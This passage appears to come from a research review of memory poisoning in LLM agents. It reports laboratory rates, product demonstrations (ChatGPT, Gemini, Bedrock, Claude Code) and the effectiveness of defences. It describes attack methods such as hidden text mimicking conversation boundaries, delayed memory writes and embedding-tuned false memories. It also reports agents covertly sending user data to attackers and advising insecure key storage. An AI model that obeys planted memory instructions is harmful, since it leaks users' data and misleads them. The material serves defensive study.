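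The write step happens once for each hostile text, but retrieval and use can happen again in every later session, so low rates for those two steps may only postpone the harm. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of action goals, an entry that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stored would take effect in about 56% of related sessions (94% × 60%). If sessions were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action would reach 92% after three. They aren't independent, because a model that ignores an entry once may well ignore it again. However many sessions follow, the risk from one hostile text cannot exceed the 6.5% write rate.

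The full-memory runs in MemoryDojo show how the chance of something going wrong is higher over many sessions than in one. With Memora, only 5% of later tasks went wrong, but 45% of runs included at least one of them.

### The part played by relevance

Pulipaka and colleagues tested what happens after a false memory has been stored. They added 400 false memories, half about behaviour and half about actions, to a memory that also held harmless entries. Because they added the entries directly, a model that rarely stores hostile text faced as many later tests as the others. Each test began a new session without the original document. The behaviour tests were conversations of three to six turns, while the action tests ran in a simulated OpenClaw environment. Only half the requests related to the false memory.

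In the table, the first figure in each pair is for related requests and the second for unrelated ones.

| Model | Behaviour, retrieval | Behaviour, use | Action, retrieval | Action, use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 5% | 42% / 0% | 98% / 13% | 83% / 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% / 6% | 54% / 0% | 96% / 13% | 79% / 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% / 6% | 69% / 2% | 94% / 14% | 60% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% / 3% | 83% / 5% | 95% / 13% | 89% / 17% |
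| Kimi K2.6 | 91% / 8% | 78% / 5% | 95% / 18% | 82% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 95% / 5% | 85% / 6% | 95% / 15% | 80% / 11% |

Differences of a few points between models mean little because the margins of error reach about 10 points. The gap between related and unrelated requests is far too large to be due to chance. It appears both in which entries the memory manager selects and in whether the model then acts on them.

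For related requests, complete attacks succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of behaviour cases and 3.0% to 66.0% of action cases, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, they succeeded in 0% to 1% of behaviour cases and 0% to 5% of action cases. The 3.0% figure reflects Claude Sonnet 4.6's low write rate.

Multiplying rates from separate tests can overstate these end-to-end figures. For GPT-5.4 and action goals, a write rate of 97%, a retrieval rate of 98% and a use rate of 83% multiply to 79%, but the highest end-to-end figure for any model was 66.0%. One likely reason is that the false memories that are easiest to store aren't always the ones a model will act on, and averaging each rate separately hides this mismatch.

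Pulipaka and colleagues call the main failure contextual assimilation. A planted entry works best when it resembles something useful for the task, such as a user's preference or a step in a workflow, because the model can follow it while still appearing to do what the user asked. For example, if a user wants to export a report, a note about where exports go is the kind of information memory should supply. Nothing about the note is obviously suspicious, and the user still gets a finished report.

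An attacker can take advantage of this by guessing what the user will ask. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model repeatedly reword a false memory to bring its embedding closer to a set of likely requests, while a second model checked that the meaning stayed the same. The method required no access to the victim's memory. Someone attacking the support agent could easily guess a future request, because tickets about failed syncing are bound to come up again.

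An agent with a poisoned entry behaves almost normally on unrelated requests, so a tester who tries a handful of random tasks would probably conclude that it is clean. To find the problem, the tester would need to choose a task close to the attacker's goal without knowing that goal.

Yang and colleagues found the same tendency when they mixed tasks from different fields. On four of the five systems, hostile text aimed at one field sometimes caused harm in another, but less often than in its own. The systems retrieved the text somewhat less often outside its own field, and the share of retrievals that led to harm fell more.

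Even within a single field, however, the agent in MemoryDojo acted on unrefined hostile text in only 24% of the tasks where it retrieved that text with Letta, and 14% with Mem0. Pulipaka and colleagues found rates of 60% to 89% for related action requests. The difference is probably partly because MemoryDojo counts a retrieval even if only a fragment of the text comes back, and because it tests ordinary tasks that may offer little opportunity for the attack. Refining the text raised the rate with Letta to 64%.

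### Loading by default and loading on request

Dash and colleagues always followed up with a related request in their tests, and stored entries affected the later session in 17.40% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. The table breaks these averages down by attack class. It also shows each rate multiplied by the corresponding write rate, which gives an estimate of how often the whole attack succeeds.

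| Attack class | OpenClaw, once stored | OpenClaw, whole attack | Hermes, once stored | Hermes, whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 44.23% | 8.1% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a routine reply | 13.79% | 9.4% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated for the summary | 11.31% | 5.1% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 5.93% | 0.5% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past task | 11.72% | 3.7% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
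| Harmful step in a new procedure | Does not apply | Does not apply | 61.67% | 36.0% |

Hermes loads its whole memory every time, so retrieval is almost certain to succeed and its figures almost entirely measure how often the agent used an entry. OpenClaw had to search for its entries, so its low figures reflect both sessions in which the agent never searched or didn't find the entry and sessions in which it found the entry but ignored it. MPBench doesn't separate these two kinds of failure.

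If OpenClaw was safer mainly because its agent seldom searched its memory, the agent was also missing useful notes, and making it search more often could remove some of the protection. If the agent instead found the poisoned entries and ignored them, more searching would be less likely to weaken the protection.

A false fact like the one about the diagnostics service would succeed in about one in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than one in four on Hermes. The OpenClaw estimate is less certain because only one case in twelve got past the write step, which left far fewer cases for the second test.

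The write rate alone can be a misleading measure of an attack's success. On OpenClaw, a command to remember that waits for a routine reply was nearly four times as likely to enter memory as a direct one, but much less likely to affect a later session once there, so the two kinds succeeded almost equally often from start to finish.

### Why prompt-injection detectors miss stored falsehoods

Many developers already use detectors that scan incoming text for prompt injection. Poisoned memories also start out as text the agent reads, so the same detectors might stop them too. Dash and colleagues tested four of these detectors as supplied, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning and tested those again. False alarms are harmless texts that a detector flagged as attacks.

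| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Caught, explicit markers | Caught, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
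| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its guard, was the best of the four as supplied. It caught 67.67% of attacks overall and raised few false alarms, but its detection rate halved when the text contained no explicit markers, such as an order to remember something. On this material, DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as hostile ones.

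Retraining made PIGuard much better at catching attacks without markers but slightly worse at catching the obvious ones, and it then flagged 16 times as many harmless texts. CommandSans benefited most, mainly because its false alarm rate fell from 45.00% to 8.67%. Adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse on every measure. None of the detectors caught even half of the attacks without markers, before or after these changes.

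Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and does not come from the model or its training data. With more examples, a detector that reads only the incoming text can learn more of the phrases attackers use to give orders. But it cannot learn to distinguish a false claim about a diagnostics service from a true one when both use exactly the same words.

Results from three retrained detectors on one benchmark don't rule out a better text scanner. PIGuard's improvement on attacks without markers suggests that the false claims in MPBench shared some recognisable features. But an attacker could remove many of those features by writing the same false claim in the style of a genuine help page.

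## Attacks on real products and how far laboratory results carry over

Most of the attack success rates so far come from agents that researchers set up themselves. Researchers have also poisoned the memory of commercial products and services, usually in a single successful demonstration. Such a demonstration shows that every step of the attack can work, but not how often the attack succeeds.

### ChatGPT

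Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, began examining ChatGPT soon after OpenAI gave it a memory. His post *ChatGPT* explored attacks through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. In May 2024 he reported to OpenAI that hostile text could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classing the problem as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

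Rehberger then combined the false memories with an older flaw. ChatGPT could display images from the web, and an image's address can contain text. If the address points to an attacker's server and includes the user's message, loading the image sends the message to the attacker. OpenAI had added a check on such addresses in December 2023, but only to the web version. The Mac app came out the next year without it.

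In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted page, and text on the page made it store an instruction to send every message and reply to the attacker through an invisible image. ChatGPT included its memories in each new conversation, so the leak continued in later chats unrelated to the page.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, three months after Rehberger reported the full attack. The fix stopped the app from sending messages out through images, but a website or document could still make ChatGPT store a memory.

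### Gemini

Google, unlike OpenAI, had generally kept Gemini from using sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while it was processing untrusted material. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger got around this by delaying the write until the user's next message. A hostile document made Gemini include in its summary an instruction to save some facts if the user gave a certain everyday reply. When the user gave that reply, Gemini treated the write as the user's own request.

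The false memories listed a new nickname for Rehberger, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. When he later asked Gemini how old he was, it used the false entry. MPBench's commands that wait for a routine reply work the same way, and Rehberger's demonstration shows that this method also worked on a product with safeguards against direct memory writes.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low and had not announced a fix when Rehberger published. Gemini does show a notice when it saves a memory, with a link to the saved entries, so an attentive user could catch the attack. Techzine reports that Google had responded to earlier attacks by limiting how Gemini displays links, which closed the known way of leaking data, but had not addressed delayed tool use. Both companies had therefore blocked a way to leak data, but attackers could still plant false memories. The fix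 protects a user's messages, but the chatbot can still give advice based on a false memory.

OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) is an entry on the case in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Despite its title, it describes a demonstration by researchers and reports no attack on an ordinary user.

### Amazon Bedrock agents

Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much* in October 2025. The group tested a travel assistant it had built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that companies use to create their own agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read websites. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and the service added the summary to the system instructions for later sessions.

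The test user asked the assistant to read a page about national parks that also contained invisible text. This text targeted the summarising step by imitating the formatting that marks the end of a conversation, so the summarising model treated the attacker's words as part of its own instructions. The assistant's reply about the parks looked normal, but the summary included an invented goal containing the attacker's commands.

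Several days later the user came back to book a flight. The assistant booked it and, without telling the user, sent the booking details to the attacker by requesting a web address that contained them. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack could not spread to anyone else.

Although Bedrock is a real service, Unit 42 built this assistant for the test and left Amazon's optional filter, Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that turning on the filter's prompt-attack policy gives effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that the filter and a default check on user input would stop this attack, but it does not report testing the attack with them on, or any change to Bedrock itself. Judging by the detectors that Dash and colleagues tried, a plausible false fact would be harder for such a filter to catch than an explicit command.

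### Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco poisoned Claude Code's memory with a method they call MemoryTrap, which uses a software package instead of a misleading document. The user asks the agent to set up a project, the agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. One package contains code that runs automatically on installation, a long-known way to attack developers. The code overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine and changes a global setting to add the attacker's text to every prompt. It also turns automatic memory back on if the user has disabled it.

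Cisco researchers first stored a harmless instruction in Claude Code's memory to begin each response with a set phrase, and the agent followed it every time. They then stored notes that presented insecure practices as project rules. When they asked where to keep an API key, which works like a password for an online service, the agent recommended putting it in the project's shared source code. It advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning.

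In Claude Code 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt, so they have less authority over the model. Claude Code still loads the start of its notes when a session opens, so a poisoned note can reach the model in another part of the context window. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, so a script running under that account is allowed to change settings and memories, and users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

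Anthropic has a point, because a program with the user's permissions could steal a key directly without persuading an agent to misplace it. But a developer who removes the bad package may not think to check the agent's notes, and the agent would then keep giving bad advice based on them. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a Cisco employee who co-leads an industry group's guidance on memory poisoning, stresses that the attack began with a routine developer workflow.

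MemoryTrap shows how readily an agent follows its own notes. It doesn't show how often hostile text alone would get into those notes, because a program wrote them directly. In an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security (*Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*), Cisco's Idan Habler warned that one poisoned entry can spread to other users and to the helper agents that carry out background tasks. The attack Cisco published affects every project on one user's machine, so the wider spread is a prediction.

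### Companies that plant recommendations

Some businesses already try to plant recommendations in the memories of other people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to do this. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one security vendor, in more than a dozen industries such as health, finance and legal services.

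Most major assistants let a link fill in the user's message in advance. A company can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or in an email. Clicking it opens the assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some of these prompts contained a full sales pitch. Free tools generate these buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get more citations from AI systems.

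The request reaches the assistant as the user's own message. Users are entitled to tell the assistant what to remember, so even one that refuses instructions from web pages would have no obvious reason to refuse this request. In this respect the method is simpler than Rehberger's attack on Gemini, which needed a second message from the user to make the memory write look authorised.

Microsoft's count shows that companies are attempting this, but not that they have caused harm. Harm would require a user to click the link, the assistant to save the recommendation and use it later, and the user to make a worse decision as a result. Microsoft does not report how often any of these things happened. Its most detailed example of harm, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical.

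Microsoft showed, using a fictional website, that an assistant could save the site as a trusted source after one click. It also found that the method's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Microsoft's count of 50 prompts is probably too low, though, because it came from links in emails and would miss website buttons whose links were never emailed.

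In November 2026 the trade press still presented memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). The security company Forcepoint, whose warning prompted that article, also treats it as new, and Faizan calls it an emerging attack class in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. These descriptions fit the cases above, in which researchers ran the four demonstrations and marketers wrote the links. None of the cases documents a victim who lost money or data.

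A lack of documented victims is weak evidence that few exist. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, told O'Flaherty that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, so someone who received a biased recommendation might never connect it with the link they clicked.

### Checks on live chatbots

In their main tests, Pulipaka and colleagues imitated real products' system prompts, memory tools and ways of presenting documents. To see how well the results carry over to the products themselves, they took 25 attacks that had worked on each of four models in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the public websites.

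| Product | False preferences and beliefs stored | False instructions about actions stored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 Thinking | 12 of 13 | 12 of 12 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 19 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 12 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 13 | 6 of 12 | 16 of 25 |

Claude's result looks hard to reconcile with its laboratory write rates, which were 64.2% for behaviour goals and 6.5% for action goals. But the two figures answer different questions. The laboratory rate is the share of all attacks that worked, while the live figure is the share of already successful attacks that worked again. If L stands for success in the laboratory and V for success on the live product, the overall live rate is

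P(V) = P(L) × P(V | L) + P(not L) × P(V | not L)

For Claude, multiplying the laboratory attack success rate by the share of retried attacks that also worked on the live site gives about 61% for behaviour goals (64.2% × 18/19) and 6.5% for action goals (6.5% × 6/6). These are minimum estimates of the live rates, because the researchers did not retry attacks that had failed in the laboratory, and some of those might succeed on the live site. The checks therefore don't suggest that nearly every attack on Claude would succeed.

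Claude's low success rate in the laboratory probably also explains why its sample contains so few action goals. Only 13 of 200 attempts (6.5%) succeeded, which left few attacks to choose from. The samples are small, and a score of 24 out of 25 is compatible with a true repeat rate between about 80% and 99%.

Gemini matched its imitation least well. In some runs it replied that it could not save memories even though the feature was on, and in others it reported saving a memory that never appeared in the list. The imitation may also have been less accurate, because the researchers found no memory-writing tool in the descriptions of Gemini available to them and added their own.

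The live checks covered only the write step. The evidence that these models load false memories in later sessions and act on them still comes from laboratory tests.

Even an accurate imitation can go out of date, because vendors can change their memory set-ups. Pulipaka and colleagues swapped these set-ups between models, using the same 100 combinations of document and false memory each time. The table gives the resulting write rates.

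| Model | ChatGPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5's write rate fell from 97% to 3% when only the set-up around the model changed. A vendor could therefore make a product much safer, or much less safe, by editing its system prompt and memory tool.

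### When the memory already holds correct entries

Laboratory agents often start with an empty memory, while a product may have been collecting notes for months. A January 2026 study, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested how this affects MINJA, the attack that works through ordinary-looking queries. The target agent answers clinicians' questions from health records and keeps one memory for all its users. The attack tried to make the agent return another patient's data when someone asked about the length of a certain patient's last stay in intensive care.

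The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attack. The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

| Earlier entries in memory | Attack queries | Most entries retrieved | Poisoned entry reached the model | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 62% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 100% | 38% |

The study calls the fourth column "injection success", but it explains these results by which entries the agent retrieved, so the figure here is closer to a retrieval rate than a write rate.

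The agent chose entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Questions about the same patient have a short edit distance between them, but a poisoned entry also contains a second patient's number and extra wording, which add to the distance. Two of the six earlier entries were correct answers about the patient in question, so they probably took two of the three places. That would have left one place for either a poisoned entry or one of the four general health queries.

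Retrieving ten entries removed this competition, because the agent then loaded its entire memory of six earlier entries and four from the attack. The poisoned entries always reached the model, as they did when the memory contained nothing else, but the attack succeeded 38% of the time instead of 62%. This is probably because the model also saw examples of the correct procedure and sometimes followed those.

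Correct entries therefore seem to have kept some poisoned entries from reaching the model and given it a better example when one did. With six earlier entries in memory and three retrieved, a poisoned entry reached the model in 26.67% of cases and the attack succeeded in 6.67%, which suggests that it succeeded about a quarter of the time once a poisoned entry got through. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. The attack's success rate fell from 52.94% with an empty memory to zero with six earlier entries, then rose to 27.27% when the agent retrieved ten entries.

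The experiment is too narrow for the exact figures to carry over to current products. It used two small, old models, one pair of patients and one question. With 50 versions of the attack, a success rate of 6% is only three successes. Edit distance also ignores meaning, unlike the embedding search that memory software such as Mem0 uses.

Pulipaka and colleagues found much less protection when they tested embedding search on stores of 40 to 60 memories. For related requests, a search that returned five entries included the false one in 90% to 92% of behaviour cases and 100% of action cases. Earlier memories also usually made little difference to how often false ones were stored. Across several attacks and defences, GPT-5.5 stored false preferences and beliefs in 28.5% of attempts without earlier memories and 28.4% with them.

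Differences in what the two memories contained may explain much of the disagreement. In the health-record study, two of the six earlier entries showed the right way to answer questions about the same patient. Pulipaka and colleagues filled their larger stores with harmless memories from a general collection, which would rarely cover the same subject as the false one. The full-memory runs in MemoryDojo showed that unrelated material can still help on some systems, but correct entries on the same subject are probably a stronger defence.

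According to both studies, retrieving more entries increases exposure. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the number retrieved from five to fifteen, the share of searches on unrelated subjects that returned false preferences and beliefs rose from 3–6% to 34–44%.

The health-record study argues that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be very difficult to poison this way. That may be true for a patient the agent has often answered questions about, but a new patient has no correct entries to compete with a false one. Similarly, the support agent may have thousands of good notes but none about a new error code, so a false page about that code would have little competition.

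## Screening what is written to memory

The support agent's note about the false diagnostics service would do no harm if the memory software refused to save it. A write gate is a program that checks each candidate entry, often together with the text it came from, before it reaches the store. The gate then stores the entry, holds it until somebody confirms it, or refuses it. Forcepoint proposes giving each entry a risk score to guide this choice. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, Forcepoint's scheme also lets the software store an entry but mark it as untrusted.

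A gate on memory writes has to cover all four write channels that Dash and colleagues identify, not just commands to remember something. Most memory systems have no such gate. Ding and colleagues found that these systems usually decide what to write using a fixed extraction policy.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, describe a gate simple enough to follow in full. It gives a language model the candidate entry and its source, and asks how strongly the source supports the entry on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks K times and averages the answers:

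p = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The recommended settings are K = 5 and a threshold of 0.7, so the gate stores the entry if p is at least 0.7 and rejects it otherwise. If Alice's graduation year is 2012 in the conversation but 2015 in the candidate entry, the scores should be low.

Zhang and Li tested the gate on sets of candidate entries, half of which were wrong. With short, clear invented sources, 1.2% of the entries it stored were wrong, and it kept every correct one. With two sets of real conversations, 34.1% and 36.7% of the stored entries were wrong. In the first of these sets, the gate also rejected 42% of the correct facts, because people had often only implied them or spread them over many turns.

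This gate catches a model's own mistakes, as Zhang and Li intended, by comparing each entry with its source. It would probably accept the note about the diagnostics service, because the attacker's page clearly but falsely states that the service is approved.

### Narrower rules on what to save

The easiest defence is to tell the agent to save less. Some systems do the opposite. The instructions in *Uni-Mem* (2026), which trains a model to manage memory, include "Capture every fact the conversation states". They also contain a write gate, but it only requires the model to search its memory for duplicates, outdated entries and contradictions before writing. This search would miss a false claim about a new error code, because no existing entry would contradict it.

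How narrow a rule should be depends on the agent's work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a medical agent must not miss a mention of a drug allergy, while a casual chat assistant can tolerate gaps.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four ways of putting a narrow rule into the prompt. The plain rule forbids the assistant from forming memories based on instructions in outside content. The optimised rule is a longer version that a program refined against attacks. The third method puts tags around outside content and adds a strict reminder not to save anything inside them, and the fourth combines the tags with the plain rule. They ran their original attack against each defence, and then a version adapted to that defence.

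The table shows how often the model wrote false preferences and beliefs to memory when it used its own memory tool. The first figure in each pair is for the original attack and the second is for the adapted one.

| Model | No defence | Plain rule | Optimised rule | Tags | Tags and plain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
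| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

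The plain rule did little for four of the six models. The optimised rule reduced the write rate to zero for Claude and Gemini, even against the adapted attack. For Kimi K2.6, the write rate under the optimised rule was 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the attack was adapted. DeepSeek's rate also rose, to 25.2% in the results table and 21.8% in the text.

No single method was best for every model. Tags protected Kimi well but hardly helped DeepSeek, for which the optimised rule worked better. A developer who changes the underlying model would therefore have to retest the defence. The zeros also don't prove immunity, because in several cases the adapted attack did worse than the original, so the search for a stronger attack didn't always find one.

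With the plain and optimised rules, all the models still saved what users directly asked them to save. That is reassuring for a personal assistant, but the support agent is supposed to learn from what it reads. A rule against saving outside content would also block genuine fixes it finds on vendors' websites, and testing with direct user requests does not measure that loss.

A rule of this kind also relies on the model recognising which text came from outside. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, placed a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent not to save rules from external sources unless the user explicitly confirmed them. They tested the reminder on Claude Code and OpenClaw with two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Max, using a planted rule about calendar invitations.

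| Agent | Form of the outside material | Write rate without reminder | Write rate with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Image | 65.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Code | PDF | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Code | Plain text | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| OpenClaw | Image | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenClaw | PDF | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenClaw | Plain text | 100.0% | 66.7% |

The content was the same in all three forms. Huang and colleagues suggest that even without the reminder, agents trust images and PDFs less because they usually have to open these files with a tool, and the software is more likely to mark a tool's output as untrusted. Plain text can go straight into the task, where nothing separates it from the user's words. This would also explain why the reminder helped so little with plain text.

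The reminder also told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on a stored rule if doing so might disclose information. This part had almost no effect. Once the rule was in memory, agents with the reminder disclosed information in 96.7% of later sessions on both products, compared with 96.7% and 97.8% without it. An instruction that keeps a rule from being stored may therefore not stop an agent from acting on a rule already in memory.

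### Asking the user to confirm

A gate can leave doubtful cases to a person. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, includes a procedure for this. When an agent proposes a write, the software shows a reviewer how the entry would change the store and saves it only if the reviewer approves. The procedure also covers deleting and merging entries.

Whether human review of memory writes works depends on how carefully people look. The best figures come from approvals of commands, not memory writes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6%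 of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic check, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Even so, a memory write could be harder to judge than a dangerous command. It is clear what a command that deletes files will do, but the note about the diagnostics service looks routine. The support worker who sees the request may not know which services the company has approved.

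Claude Code users reject plans more readily than permission requests, turning down 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. This may be because plans appear less often and give users more to think about, but users may also just want something done differently. A short list of proposed memories at the end of a session might get more attention than a prompt for each one, but neither Anthropic nor *memorywire* reports testing this.

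### Filters and model judges

Automatic gates can check every entry without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. The simplest ones search for phrases that attackers often use, so they miss false claims stated in ordinary language. Detectors built for prompt injection miss these too. Other gates measure how unusual an entry is. A novelty filter compares it with what is already in memory, while a perplexity filter measures how poorly a language model predicts its text.

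Filters of the second kind rely on hostile entries looking different from genuine ones. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) argues that an attacker can make a forged entry look ordinary, or plant so many similar ones that they become the norm. It also criticises cryptographic signatures, which show that an authorised program wrote an entry but not that the entry is true. A hijacked plug-in with permission to write could therefore produce entries that pass both checks.

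*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen defences on 1,227 attacks and ten models. Some attacks used a single memory entry whose harmful content was visible when the agent wrote it. Others split the harmful content across several entries. For example, one entry might record that there are two servers, another that the newer one is faster, and a third its address. The remaining attacks planted a rule that took effect only in a certain situation, such as preparing a month-end report. The table gives the share of later answers that matched the attacker's aim.

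| Defence | All attacks | Single entry | Split across entries | Waits for a situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Perplexity filter, standard | 58.64% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% |
| Perplexity filter, adapted | 30.47% | 20.72% | 28.12% | 36.97% |
| Novelty filter | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| Consistency check before writing | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
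| Model as judge before writing | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Combination of methods | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The standard perplexity filter was the worst choice because it barely reduced the attacks and lowered accuracy on harmless tasks from 94.40% to 61.28%. Accuracy stayed above 93% with the other defences in the table. The best results came from combining a consistency check, a novelty filter and a retrieval step that gives more weight to reliable sources, but about one answer in nine still served the attacker.

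Gao and colleagues conclude that checks at the write step have a structural blind spot for attacks whose harm appears only later. Their results support this for the consistency check, which reduced single-entry attacks by 89% but split attacks by only 56% and waiting ones by 64%. The model judge is a partial exception, since it reduced single-entry attacks by 73% and waiting ones by 75%. More waiting attacks than single-entry ones still got past the judge, mainly because more of them succeeded without any check. A judge can flag a rule about month-end reports as suspicious before any report is due. A split message is harder to flag if the judge sees only one harmless-looking piece at a time.

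The single entries in this benchmark were obviously harmful, so a more plausible false claim could get past these gates more often than those entries did.

Another approach is to look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Pulipaka and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on these activations. Given one poisoned document and one harmless one, the best single-layer probes ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Outside developers can't use probes on closed models because they don't have access to the activations. The poisoned documents contained text designed to make the assistant save something, and the probes may have learned to recognise that text. If so, they would be less useful against a plain false statement.

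### Trust scores for entries

A gate can also combine several checks into a trust score, a number the software uses to decide whether to store an entry. The health-record study, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried this with an agent that writes database queries for clinicians. A second copy of the agent's model scored each candidate entry from 0 to 1 based on whether the generated code was safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer agreed with the correct one in the dataset. The software then adjusted the score after further checks, including a search for phrases that redirect one patient's records to another's.

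The researchers sent 101 poisoned queries in each of two runs, which differed in the model.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate entries | 23 | 151 |
| Refused | 23 | 69 |
| Scores of refused entries | 0 to 0.4 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Scores of stored entries | – | All 1.0 |
| Poisoned entries among those stored | 0 | 54 |

In the first run, no poisoned entries got into memory because nothing was stored at all. The gate refused harmless entries as well as poisoned ones, which would make long-term memory useless. The run is also a weak test of the score, because the memory layer explicitly blocked only two of the 101 poisoned queries. The guard had probably stopped many of the others before they reached the memory layer.

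In the second run, two thirds of what the agent stored was poisoned, and every poisoned entry had the highest possible score. Calibrating the threshold, as the study recommends, would not have helped here, because no score fell between 0.40 and 1.0 and every threshold in that range would have admitted the same 82 entries. A filter on the same score at retrieval would also have let all of them through.

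The study calls the result a "confidence filter" rather than a "security filter". The guard's score reflects how convincing an entry looks to the model, while a gate needs to know how likely the entry is to be poisoned. Bayes' rule shows how the two are related:

P(poisoned | top score) / P(honest | top score) = [P(top score | poisoned) / P(top score | honest)] × [P(poisoned) / P(honest)]

The last fraction is the odds that an entry is poisoned before anyone scores it. A top score lowers those odds only if poisoned entries get top scores less often than honest ones. If both get them equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the score provides no information. Attackers can raise that fraction by choosing wording that sounds justified and precise, whereas honest users have no reason to tailor their wording to the guard. If poisoned entries then get top scores more often than honest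 ones, a top score raises the odds that an entry is poisoned.

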